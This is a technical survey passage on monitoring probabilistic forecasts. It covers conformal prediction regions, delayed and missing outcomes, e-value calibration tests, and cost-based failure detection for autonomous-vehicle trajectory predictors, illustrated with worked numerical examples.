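The guarantee is an average over runs. Suppose the circle contains the other car in 99 per cent of forecasts on open roads and 75 per cent at junctions. If one forecast in six is at a junction, the overall rate is 95 per cent. A planner that uses this overall rate at a junction will put the chance of a miss at 5 per cent when it is actually 25 per cent.

No method can guarantee the stated probability in every possible situation without further assumptions. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) cites earlier proofs that such a method would need infinitely wide intervals on average, even for independent data. An engineer can still calibrate a few broad situations separately, such as junctions and open roads, if each has enough runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing each residual by a second model's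 estimate of its size. This gives wider regions to forecasts that look difficult, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all runs, including those in which the monitor confirms nothing. In the direct algorithm, at most 5 per cent of all runs can end in a wrong confirmation. If the monitor confirms the requirement in only 100 of 1,000 runs, all 50 permitted errors could be among them, so half of its confirmations could be wrong. The paper's proof supports only this weaker statement about all runs. Its theorem is easy to read as a guarantee about each confirmation, because it gives the probability of success as at least 95 per cent "if" the predicted margin is large enough.

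The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, but a deployed monitor usually keeps one set, so its true coverage depends on which runs happened to be drawn. With 99 runs, that coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 95 per cent and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About one set in 40 gives coverage below 90 per cent.

The survey by Lindemann and colleagues includes corrections for this. To be 95 per cent sure that the chosen set gives at least 95 per cent coverage, the simplest correction needs about 640 runs. An exact calculation needs only 59 if the largest score is used as the radius, because the chance that all 59 scores fall below the true 95 per cent limit is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

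### When conditions change

If the engineer calibrates in summer and the car drives in snow, the runs are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues restore it under the assumption that the distance between the old and new conditions is at most ε. One such distance is *total variation*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two conditions.

With this distance, up to ε of the probability may move from small residuals to large ones. The monitor compensates by choosing a higher quantile, at level 1 − δ + ε. For a 95 per cent guarantee, that level is 0.95 + ε.

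| Permitted shift ε | Score to use from 99 runs | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98th smallest | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest, the largest | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | none | no number is enough |

Once the shift reaches δ, all the permitted failures could come from the change in conditions, and no finite region remains valid.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea with a target of 80 per cent. In an example based on F-16 altitudes, they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet and estimated the shift at 0.142. The corrected direct algorithm reached its target and the uncorrected one did not. In a simulation of a robot arm moving a box past a human inspector, they moved the box's starting area by one centimetre along two axes and estimated the shift at 0.051. Some of that shift may be sampling noise, but if the estimate is accurate,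 even this small change would rule out a 95 per cent guarantee.

The correction also requires knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of runs under the new conditions, which were needed to check their theory. An engineer who had those runs could use them to recalibrate instead. An engineer without them would have to guess ε, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the guess.

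### Correcting the region with late outcomes

A monitor that keeps running receives new outcomes all the time and can use them to adjust its regions. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this with a *working miss level*. If the level is 0.1, the monitor draws a region that would have missed 10 per cent of recent outcomes. After each new outcome, it updates the level:

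new level = old level + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and widens later regions, while each hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. If the level drops below zero, the region becomes unlimited.

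This rule assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when it arrives τ steps after the forecast. Their update is

α(t + τ) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)),

where α(t) is the working level for the forecast due at step t, α without a time is the target miss rate, and err(t) records whether that forecast missed.

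In the running example, τ is 30. When F0 comes due, its outcome corrects the level that F0 used, and F30, which the predictor issues at that moment, uses the corrected level. The outcome of F1 corrects the level for F31, and so on. The levels therefore form 30 separate sequences, such as the one for F0, F30 and F60 and the one for F1, F31 and F61, and outcomes in one sequence don't affect the levels in another. Within each sequence there is no delay, so the original theory applies, but each sequence is updated only every three seconds.

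If snow begins to fall and 30 forecasts in a row miss, each sequence records only one of the misses and lowers its level only from 0.1 to 0.091. The regions also widen because the large new residuals enter the window of recent scores that the monitor uses to calculate its quantiles.

These corrections push the miss rate towards the target no matter how bad the predictor is, so good coverage does not prove that the predictor is good. Judging the predictor requires separate tests, such as lagged e-values.

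### The cost of delay in the guarantee

El Halabi and Brandt prove a limit on how far the average miss rate over T steps can be from the target. If every sequence starts at the same level α₁, the limit is

τ × max(α₁, 1 − α₁) / (γT) + τ/T.

The table applies it to 3,000 steps (five minutes in the running example), with a step size of 0.01 and the target and starting levels both set to 0.1.

| | One-step delay | 30-step delay |
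|---|---|---|
| Updates in each sequence | 3,000 | 100 |
| First term | 0.9 / 30 = 0.03 | 30 × 0.9 / 30 = 0.9 |
| Second term | 1 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0003 | 30 / 3,000 = 0.01 |
| Limit on the error | about 0.03 | 0.91 |

For a target miss rate of 10 per cent and a one-step delay, as in the original method, the theorem guarantees a miss rate between about 7 and 13 per cent. It guarantees nothing if the delay is 30 steps, because the limit then allows any miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The monitor would need 90,000 steps, or two and a half hours, to bring the limit back to 3 percentage points either side of the target.

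A larger step size also lowers the limit but makes the regions erratic. With a step size of 0.3, the limit after five minutes is 0.04, but a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.17. That sequence then produces unlimited regions until it has recorded six hits, which takes 18 seconds.

Most of this cost comes from splitting the updates into separate sequences. Wang and Hyndman analyse a rule that keeps one shared threshold for each horizon and adjusts it at every step with the newest available outcome. The threshold is a distance in metres instead of a miss level, and the theorem requires the residuals to have an upper limit. If residuals stay below 10 metres, the step size is 0.1 metres and the threshold starts at zero, the limit for 3,000 checked forecasts is

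10 / (0.1 × 3,000) + 30 / 3,000 ≈ 0.033 + 0.01 = 0.043.

Here, the delay adds only about one percentage point.

The shared threshold can rise too far, though. After a sudden change, the 30 forecasts already issued may all miss, and each miss widens later regions by 9 centimetres. In that case, the threshold will have risen by 2.7 metres by the time the first corrected forecast comes due, even if one metre would have been enough.

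Both limits concern the average over the whole period. If a monitor's regions miss for 30 consecutive seconds of a five-minute period and hold for the rest, its miss rate is exactly 10 per cent. Wang and Hyndman note that long-run calibration may give no protection in a short window, but a planner in traffic needs protection in short windows.

### How long a residual stays informative

The theorem covers the worst case. In practice, a late outcome may be useful or nearly worthless. El Halabi and Brandt propose comparing the delay, τ, with the memory length, L, which is the time over which residuals keep their influence. They call r = τ/L the *delay-to-memory ratio*.

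In the simplest case, an AR(1) process, each residual is φ times the previous one plus random noise. Residuals k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ. The memory L is −1/ln φ, the number of steps after which this correlation has fallen to about 37 per cent. For φ = 0.99, the memory is about 100 steps, so a delay of 30 steps gives a delay-to-memory ratio of 0.3, and the correlation is still 0.74 when the outcome arrives. For φ = 0.95, the memory is 19.5 steps, so the same delay gives a ratio of 1.5, and the correlation is only 0.21.

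The team simulated several kinds of residuals with delays of 1 to 40 steps and a target miss rate of 0.1. They judged the regions by an interval score, which is the width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. If the ratio determines performance, the scores for processes with different memory lengths should fall on a single curve when plotted against it. The table shows how much the scatter shrank when the scores were plotted against the ratio instead of the delay.

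| Residuals | What persists over time | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | the error itself | 79% |
| GARCH(1,1) | the typical size of errors | 46% |
| Switching between two regimes | the average error | 9% |
| Switching between two regimes | the spread of errors | 27% |
| Switching between two regimes | both | 10% |

For AR(1) residuals, the regions were generally better than for independent residuals when the ratio was below about 1, where large step sizes worked best, but this advantage disappeared at higher ratios. Some of the gain came from missing too often, since coverage fell to 83 to 86 per cent for the most persistent process at short delays. Delay made no difference for independent residuals, because their past errors contain no information about future ones.

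GARCH residuals have unpredictable signs, but large errors tend to follow large errors. The ratio showed no clear threshold for the overall score, but it was a better guide to whether the monitor should scale its regions by the current size of errors. Scaling generally helped when the ratio was below 1 and did harm when it was higher, because the size of errors had changed by the due time. The same was true when residuals switched between regimes with different spreads. In that case, using the ratio reduced the scatter in the benefit of scaling by more than 80 per cent. However, these tests gave the monitor the true current size of errors, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

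Abrupt changes have no memory length, so the team measured how long coverage took to recover. Longer delays generally deepened the drop in coverage but did not consistently prolong it. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, recovery took 131 steps with a 5-step delay and 114 with a 40-step delay. The team chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the results, and the longest delays got larger ones. This makes long delays look better than they would in a car, where the monitor's step size must be set before the change.

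An engineer could estimate the memory length from recorded residuals, but overlapping forecasts complicate this. F0 and F1 share 2.9 seconds of the same future, so a sudden braking manoeuvre can cause similar residuals in both, even if the predictor is as good as possible. F0 and F30 do not overlap. Wang and Hyndman cite a standard result that, for stationary series, the errors of the best linear forecast are uncorrelated once they are a full horizon apart. When the predictor issues F30, the newest outcome belongs to F0, one horizon earlier. For an ideal predictor, this outcome would not help to predict the direction of F30's error. It helps if the predictor has a fault that lasts longer than three seconds, and it can help to set the width of the region if the traffic stays difficult for that long.

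## What do late outcomes prove about the forecaster?

A single late outcome is weak evidence about the predictor, so a monitor has to add up outcomes until the predictor's stated probabilities become hard to believe. This is difficult when forecasts overlap, or when outcomes are wrong, missing or changed by the forecast itself.

### Where each outcome falls in its forecast

Counting hits and misses throws information away, because a car just outside the forecast region and a car 20 metres outside it both count as one miss. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) keeps more. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y is the outcome, the PIT is

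Z = F(Y),

which is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to and including the outcome. Suppose the predictor's forecast for the other car's position along its lane is a normal distribution with a mean of 45 metres and a standard deviation of 4. If the car brakes and gets only to 36 metres, the PIT is 0.012.

As with Wilkinson and Ferro's percentiles, the probability integral transform (PIT) values of a calibrated predictor spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cluster in the middle means its distributions are too wide. If the values pile up near 0, the predictor places cars too far ahead, and if they pile up at both ends, its distributions are too narrow. This check requires a predictor that outputs a full distribution, for example by placing a bell curve around each candidate endpoint.

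A position on a road has two coordinates, so "up to and including" has no single meaning. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, solve this for weather maps by reducing each forecast and outcome to one number. They show that almost any function for doing this is valid and recommend using several simple ones. For a car, these could include distance along the lane, which would reveal forecasts that misjudge braking, and distance from the lane's centre, for those that misjudge lane changes.

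Forecasts can be wrong even when their PITs are evenly spread. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) give an example in which the next value is normally distributed around the present one. Each time, the forecaster issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on a coin toss. Every forecast is wrong, but the upward and downward shifts balance out, so the PITs are exactly uniform.

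### Calibration at lag h

Let Z(t) be the PIT of the forecast issued at step t, with a horizon of h steps. The forecasts are *calibrated at lag h* if, for every t,

Z(t) is uniform on (0, 1), given Z(0), …, Z(t − h).

The condition covers only the PITs that already exist at the issue time. In the running example, F0's PIT must therefore not help predict F30's. The PITs of F1 to F29 may be closely related to F30's even if the predictor has no fault, because those forecasts overlap with F30.

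At lag 1, the definition makes all the PITs independent. At lag 30, one surprise can make many forecasts in a row miss. Suppose the driver ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared at 2.95 seconds. From 4.0 seconds onwards, the car is more than 4 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. The predictor issued forecasts F10 to F29 before the braking began, and they come due between 4.0 and 5.9 seconds. If their regions extend 4 metres each way, all 20 miss because of one event that nobody could have foreseen.

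### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A significance test at the 5 per cent level wrongly rejects a calibrated predictor 5 times in 100, provided the engineer fixes the number of outcomes in advance. A monitor repeats the test after every outcome, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. For a standard test of an average, testing ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 19 per cent. A monitor that repeats the test indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

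Waiting until the end avoids this but can hide a fault. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year. The PITs for the whole year may then look uniform, although the forecasts were biased throughout.

### Betting against the forecaster

An *e-value* is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can be read as the payout on a bet of one unit against the hypothesis. For a predictor that claims a miss rate of 10 per cent, a gambler who suspects 20 per cent could use

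- E = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 after a miss,
- E = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89 after a hit.

If the predictor's claim is true, the expected payout is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the bet is fair.

At lag 1, the gambler can stake all the capital on each new forecast, so the capital is the product of the e-values so far. After 20 outcomes, the capital is about 0.5 if there were two misses, which matches the predictor's claimed rate, and about 62 if there were eight.

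If the hypothesis is true, the probability that this capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). Suppose many gamblers start with one unit each and stop on reaching 20. Their average capital can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 can reach 20. The monitor may therefore check after every outcome and reject the predictor as soon as the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true miss rate is 20 per cent, rejection takes about 67 outcomes.

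A gambler rarely knows the true miss rate in advance, so Arnold and colleagues learn the bet from past PITs. They fit a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and use its density at the next PIT as the e-value. If earlier PITs had clustered near 0 and 1, the fitted distribution might have both parameters equal to 0.5. The braking car's PIT of 0.012 would then multiply the capital by 2.9, while a PIT of 0.5 would multiply it by 0.64.

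The team tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations over about five years, using a more flexible curve than the beta. For 24-hour wind forecasts at Schwerin, the capital passed 10 million at the end of 2011 and then fell almost to zero. It fell because the forecasts' bias changed direction and bets based on the old bias began to lose, not because the forecasts improved. The rejection in 2011 remains valid, but a monitor that reported only the latest value would no longer show it.

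### Why the product fails when forecasts overlap

In an extreme case, the 30 overlapping forecasts F0 to F29 would always hit or miss together. Because the predictor is calibrated, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all 30 miss. If they did, the product of their e-values would be 2³⁰, or about a billion. The expected value of the product would therefore exceed 100 million, when it should be at most 1. A single braking manoeuvre would be enough to make the monitor reject a good predictor.

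Each e-value is fair given what was known when the predictor issued the forecast. By the time the monitor multiplies it in, the previous forecast's outcome may have revealed how this one will turn out, which would make a bet placed at that point easy to win.

Arnold and colleagues' first repair splits the forecasts into h interleaved sequences, as El Halabi and Brandt did for delayed conformal updates. With h = 30, one sequence is F0, F30, F60 and so on. Within a sequence, each outcome arrives by the time of the next forecast, so multiplying is safe. The monitor averages the 30 products. If F0 to F29 all miss, every product doubles from 1 to 2, so the average is 2.

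This average is a valid e-value at any time chosen in advance, but the monitor can't use the outcomes so far to decide when to stop. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it stops immediately if F0 hits and otherwise waits until all 30 misses have come in.

| Outcome of F0 | Probability | Average of the products when the monitor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.9 | (0.89 + 29) / 30 ≈ 0.996 |
| Miss | 0.1 | 2 |

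The expected value is about 1.10, above the fair-bet value of 1, because the monitor stops before counting 29 losses that were already certain. Counting the 29 outcomes that follow the decision to stop brings the expected value back to 1 but delays the alarm by almost three seconds.

### How a threshold of 20 becomes 185

The second repair lets the monitor raise the alarm at once. It replaces each of the h products by the highest value that the product has reached so far, averages these maxima, and raises the threshold from 1/α to

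e × ln(h) × 1/α,

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. For h = 30 and α = 0.05, this is 2.718 × 3.401 × 20 ≈ 185.

The extra factor comes from a result on combining p-values. By Ville's inequality, one divided by a sequence's highest product is a valid p-value. Multiplying the harmonic mean of the 30 p-values by e × ln(30), about 9.2, gives a valid p-value no matter how the 30 depend on each other.

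Because the products grow exponentially, a threshold nine times higher takes less than nine times as long to reach. If the true miss rate is 20 per cent and all the sequences rise together, each needs about 118 outcomes, or six minutes. A monitor that kept only F0, F30, F60 and so on could use the threshold of 20 and would need about 67 outcomes, or less than three and a half minutes. Keeping all the sequences helps when they differ, because a few that rise quickly can lift the average over the threshold.

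*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses the same split but divides the permitted error probability among the sequences. Applied to e-values, this method would raise an alarm when any one of the 30 products reaches 600. It is better for a fault that appears in a single sequence, because the averaging rule would need a product of over 5,000.

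This difficulty also arises outside forecasting. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain that evidence valid for an observer with limited information may be invalid for one who knows more, so averaging evidence from the two observers is unsafe. They prove that functions called *adjusters* can convert the evidence before it is averaged, and that such a conversion is, in a formal sense, necessary.

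### Nine models of inflation

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied these tests to nine models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. It compared the e-values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test of whether PITs are uniform, applied once to the whole period.

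The table shows forecasts one month ahead, for which the plain product is valid. The dynamic factor model condenses many economic series into a few common trends, and the random forest is a machine-learning method. The team treated an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection.

| Model and region | Peak e-value | p-value of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model, US | about 10⁴, in the 1990s | 0.97 |
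| Dynamic factor model, euro area | about 10⁷, after late 2022 | 0.815 |
| Random forest, US | about 10¹⁴ | near 0 |
| Random forest, euro area | about 100, later below 1 | 0.004 |

The ordinary test found nothing wrong in the first two rows. The American forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two faults nearly cancelled over the whole period. With 108 combinations of model, region and horizon, about one false rejection at the 1 per cent level would be unsurprising, but chance can't plausibly explain values in the millions.

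Three versions of a more elaborate model, the Bayesian vector autoregression, were consistently overconfident. Their e-values for the United States reached between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Grob and colleagues conclude that simpler models were often surprisingly well calibrated. But in their results, three simple models were notably miscalibrated in one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States.

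The tests generally lost power at longer horizons. The euro area data had only 175 monthly forecasts, so at the 12-month horizon each of the 12 sequences contained about 14 forecasts, and the method needs the first several to fit its curve. For some models, the ordinary test rejected calibration at long horizons while the e-values stayed flat. But the ordinary test treats overlapping forecasts as independent and may have counted one surprise many times, so its rejections don't show that it is the better guide.

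### Showing that a predictor is good enough

A low e-value is not evidence of calibration, because the monitor may have too few outcomes or may be betting on the wrong fault. Li and Zhu distinguish between failing to rule out a procedure and certifying it. They calculate an interval for the average miss rate that holds simultaneously at all times, and certify a procedure only when the whole interval lies below the tolerated rate.

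A predictor is hard to certify when its true miss rate is close to the limit. If a rule has at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying any predictor that misses more than 10 per cent of the time, it also has at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying one that misses exactly 10 per cent of the time, however long it runs. Just below the limit, the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so a predictor with a true miss rate of 9 per cent needs about four times as many as one with a rate of 8 per cent. Li and Zhu suggest allowing a margin in advance, for example by designing regions for a 10 per cent miss rate and certifying that the rate is below 12 per cent.

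All of these tests take the observed outcome as the truth. In traffic, it may be mismeasured, missing or a result of the forecast.

### When the outcome shares the forecaster's error

A car's monitor and its predictor often rely on the same tracker. Suppose the tracker places all other cars 3 metres too far ahead. The predictor extends one car's tracked path and forecasts that it will be 48 metres ahead. The tracker later reports 48 metres, so the monitor confirms the forecast. That car is really 45 metres ahead, and the planner has 3 metres less room than the forecast showed. The same error is in both the forecast and the later measurement, so it cancels when the monitor compares them. Finkbeiner and colleagues used such cancellation to sharpen verdicts, but here it hides the fault.

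Errors that the predictor and the tracker do not share cause the opposite problem. Suppose the predictor's distribution for the true position is correct and has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the tracker adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres. The reported positions then have a standard deviation of 1.25 metres around the forecast. A region meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes contains only 81 per cent of the reported positions, and the gambler who bet on a 20 per cent miss rate will soon reject a calibrated predictor.

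A long run of confirmed forecasts shows only that the predictor correctly predicts the tracker's reports, and a rejection shows only that the predictor's probabilities do not fit those reports. Determining whether the predictor or the tracker is at fault requires a second sensor with different weaknesses, such as a laser scanner alongside a camera.

### When nobody sees the outcome

A forecast of another car's position usually stays inconclusive if a lorry hides the car at the forecast time, or if the car has turned off and left sensor range. But if the forecast position is visible and the road there is empty, the monitor can refute the forecast, wherever the car went.

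When an outcome never arrives, the monitor can leave the gambler's capital unchanged. This is valid if, given everything known when the forecast was issued, the chance of losing the outcome doesn't depend on whether the forecast was right. The test then keeps its false alarm rate and only becomes slower, needing about twice as many forecasts when half the outcomes are missing.

Conformal regions need a different correction, because they should adapt as if every outcome had arrived. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed one for a robot arm whose human teacher corrects it only now and then. Their rule adjusts the region's radius q only when an outcome appears:

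new q = old q + (γ / p) × (miss − α),

where γ is the step size, α the target miss rate and p the probability of seeing the outcome. In the earlier example with a shared threshold, a miss added 9 centimetres. If only half the outcomes are visible, it adds 18, to make up for the misses that nobody recorded.

In a test on Amazon's share price with 10 per cent of outcomes visible, small and medium step sizes kept coverage near the 90 per cent target with narrow intervals. The largest step size produced much wider intervals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies over the long run, whereas a robot's deployment is finite.

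The paper's limit on the miss rate can hold only on average over which outcomes appear, though the paper states it as if it held in every run. If by chance no outcomes appear, the radius never changes. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states the guarantee in this weaker form and explicitly assumes that each outcome appears independently at random, with a known probability. A related method in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also uses prior knowledge about the errors.

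These assumptions fit poorly when a lorry blocks the view. Once it has pulled alongside, it may hide the other car for several seconds, so the probability of seeing the next outcome is close to zero. The rule divides by this probability, so the next step becomes very large, and at exactly zero the step is undefined.

Sometimes the forecast determines which outcomes the monitor can observe. For example, a tracker that has lost a car may search for it only inside the forecast region. The monitor then receives the car's position after a hit, but after a miss it receives only the fact that the car was outside the region. Researchers call this *semi-bandit feedback*. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024) handles it for data from a fixed distribution, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) aims for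 long-run coverage without that restriction. Both methods still require each miss to be reported. If the monitor records every car that the tracker fails to find as "no outcome", it discards the misses, which are the evidence against the predictor.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In *performative prediction*, acting on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. Suppose a predictor gives an 80 per cent probability that a car in the next lane will merge. If the planner slows down to open a gap, the driver is more likely to merge, and the forecast looks better than it was. Closing the gap keeps the driver in the next lane and makes the same forecast look worse.

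Hospitals face the same problem when a risk model's alerts trigger treatment. In a hypothetical ward, the model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and about 20 deteriorate. A monitor that compares the 40 expected cases with the 20 observed would flag the model as overestimating risk. If engineers then retrain the model on these outcomes, it will estimate a 20 per cent risk for similar patients. If that is below the alert threshold, nobody treats them and about 40 of every 100 deteriorate.

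The outcomes can still be used to test a forecast of what happens with the usual response. For these patients, a forecast of 20 per cent, given the alert and the treatment, would have been right. The outcomes can also show that the model's original forecast of 40 per cent without treatment was too low, provided that treatment never does harm. The risk without treatment is then at least as high as the risk with it, so a deterioration rate well above 40 per cent among treated patients would mean that the model's figure was too low. A rate below 40 per cent would not show whether the figure was right.

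Testing the other side requires cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a setting with this structure, where a system can either issue a prediction or ask for the true answer in each round, but not both. One example is a language model's safety filter, which either judges a request itself or passes it to a human. Their method asks at random and gives each answer extra weight to represent the rounds without one. Over T rounds, it asks in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10 per cent of 1,000 rounds and 1 per cent of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

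The theorem assumes that the sequence of true answers is fixed in advance, so it does not cover outcomes that the predictions influence. The random choice would still be useful in the ward, because patients without an alert would show the untreated risk, but withholding an effective treatment to test a model would be hard to justify. A car can collect outcomes unaffected by the forecasts more safely, by running the predictor without connecting it to the planner. This tests the forecasts in traffic influenced by another driver or planner, which may differ from the traffic the car would face if it acted on the forecasts.

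### When the hard cases go missing

Cars tend to disappear at crowded junctions and behind large vehicles, where their movements are also hard to forecast. The visible outcomes then come mostly from easy cases. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, calculate how much this could matter. If the monitor sees a share π of the outcomes and a share m of those are misses, the overall miss rate can lie anywhere from

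πm to πm + (1 − π).

The lower limit assumes that every hidden forecast was a hit, and the upper limit that every one was a miss.

| Outcomes visible | Misses among them | Possible overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% to 28% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% to 55% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% to 32% |

Tu and Giesecke prove that the observed data cannot narrow these ranges, however many outcomes the monitor collects. Narrowing them requires an assumption about why outcomes go missing. The strongest such assumption, *missing completely at random*, is that every outcome has the same chance of appearing. The overall rate then equals the visible one, but the assumption does not hold in the traffic example.

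In the last row, a claimed miss rate of 10 per cent is false even if every hidden forecast was a hit. Visible outcomes alone can therefore show that a predictor misses more often than claimed, but those in the second row are not enough to show that it meets the claim.

A monitor that uses e-values can take the same precaution by counting every missing outcome as a hit, which multiplies the capital by 0.89. The capital is then never higher than it would have been with complete data, so the false alarm guarantee holds for any pattern of missing outcomes. But the monitor takes longer to detect a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is 20 per cent and a fifth of the outcomes are missing at random, the capital grows almost four times more slowly than with complete data.

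Tu and Giesecke's method borrows information from similar cases whose outcomes are visible. One test used hourly returns of American shares, with a target coverage of 90 per cent and a fifth of the outcomes visible for the shares under test. For the worst-covered tenth of those shares, coverage was 85 per cent, against 64 per cent for a fixed conformal region. A car could likewise use its forecast errors on visible cars to set the regions for a hidden one. But the data cannot show whether the visible cases resemble the hidden ones, and a car in the open may be a poor guide to one behind a lorry at a junction.

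## How well does this work on trajectory forecasts?

A forecast can miss by several metres without affecting the car that relies on it. Suppose a model predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there. If that car turns away, the forecast was wrong but the road ahead is clearer than expected. If it cuts in, an error of the same size may cause a crash. Prediction benchmarks don't measure this difference. *Closing the Loop* (2025) points out that they test predictors separately from any planner, on the assumption that more accurate forecasts always lead to better plans.

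Researchers have tested monitors that weight each forecast error by its effect on the planner, and others that look for a lasting rise in the errors.

### Comparing costs instead of positions

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, check forecasts through the planner's cost function. This function gives a higher number to a worse situation, for example when the car is close to other road users, about to collide or far from its route. The monitor works as follows:

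1. In each planning cycle, the predictor draws M possible paths for each road user.
2. For each path and each future step, the planner calculates the cost that its own plan would have. The monitor stores these M costs.
3. When that step arrives, the monitor calculates the observed cost from where everyone actually is.
4. It raises an alarm if at most n of the M stored costs are higher than the observed one.

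If the predictor expects the neighbouring car to stay in its lane, all the stored costs are low. If the car then cuts in, the observed cost exceeds them and the monitor raises an alarm, but it raises none if the car turns away. It also raises no alarm if enough of the predicted paths showed the car cutting in, because the planner could already account for that possibility.

The planner needs the predicted costs anyway, so the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The monitor checks each step as it comes due, so with the step length used in the experiments, an alarm can come half a second after the forecast. But the observed cost also depends on what the monitored car did. If the car abandons its plan and brakes, the cost may stay low and hide a bad forecast.

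### What the error bounds cover

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. With only M samples from that distribution, the monitor can misjudge the rank. Let X be the number of samples that fall in the top share p. The team proves that

- the false-positive rate is at most P(X ≤ n) = Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i),
- the false-negative rate is at most P(X > n), the same sum from n + 1 to M.

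With M = 20, p = 0.1 and n = 0, the monitor raises an alarm only if no stored cost is higher than the observed one. A false positive requires all 20 samples to miss the top tenth, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A false negative requires at least one sample in the top tenth, which has a probability of about 0.88. With n = 4, the bounds become 0.96 for false positives and 0.04 for false negatives.

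The two bounds always sum to 1, because X is either at most n or greater than n. Both describe the hardest case, where the observed cost is right at the edge of the top tenth of the predicted distribution. Errors are much rarer further from the edge. For example, if only 0.1 per cent of the distribution lies above the observed cost, the monitor with n = 0 raises an alarm 98 per cent of the time. Both error rates can therefore be low in practice, although the theorem cannot guarantee it.

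A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the random draw of the 20 samples, not how often the monitor catches real mispredictions. Even with a perfectly calibrated predictor, the observed cost lands in the top tenth in 10 per cent of cases, and an alarm in those cases counts as correct under the theorem.

The bounds also apply to a single road user at a single step. With n = 0 and a calibrated predictor, the observed cost is the highest of 21 equally likely values, and so triggers an alarm, in one check out of 21. Ten independent checks would produce at least one alarm 39 per cent of the time. The team suggests requiring several anomalies before raising an alarm, but did not test this.

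### Results on recorded driving

The main test covered 2,568 forecasts across 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The researchers looked at plots of predicted and actual paths, without seeing the costs, and labelled only 3.5 per cent of the forecasts as harmful errors.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For the other columns, the team used the threshold that worked best for each detector on the test data.

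| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the observed cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Statistical test for a rise in cost over some of the steps | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Time to collision at current speeds | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Possible collision if the other road user is hostile | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Low predicted probability of the observed position | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

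The method in the last row is closest to the running example because it evaluates positions without regard to their consequences. It did worst by a wide margin, which supports using costs when the aim is to find harmful errors.

Even with the best detector, roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. About 90 of the 2,568 forecasts were harmful. At the rates in the first row, the detector would catch 83 of them and raise about 208 false alarms.

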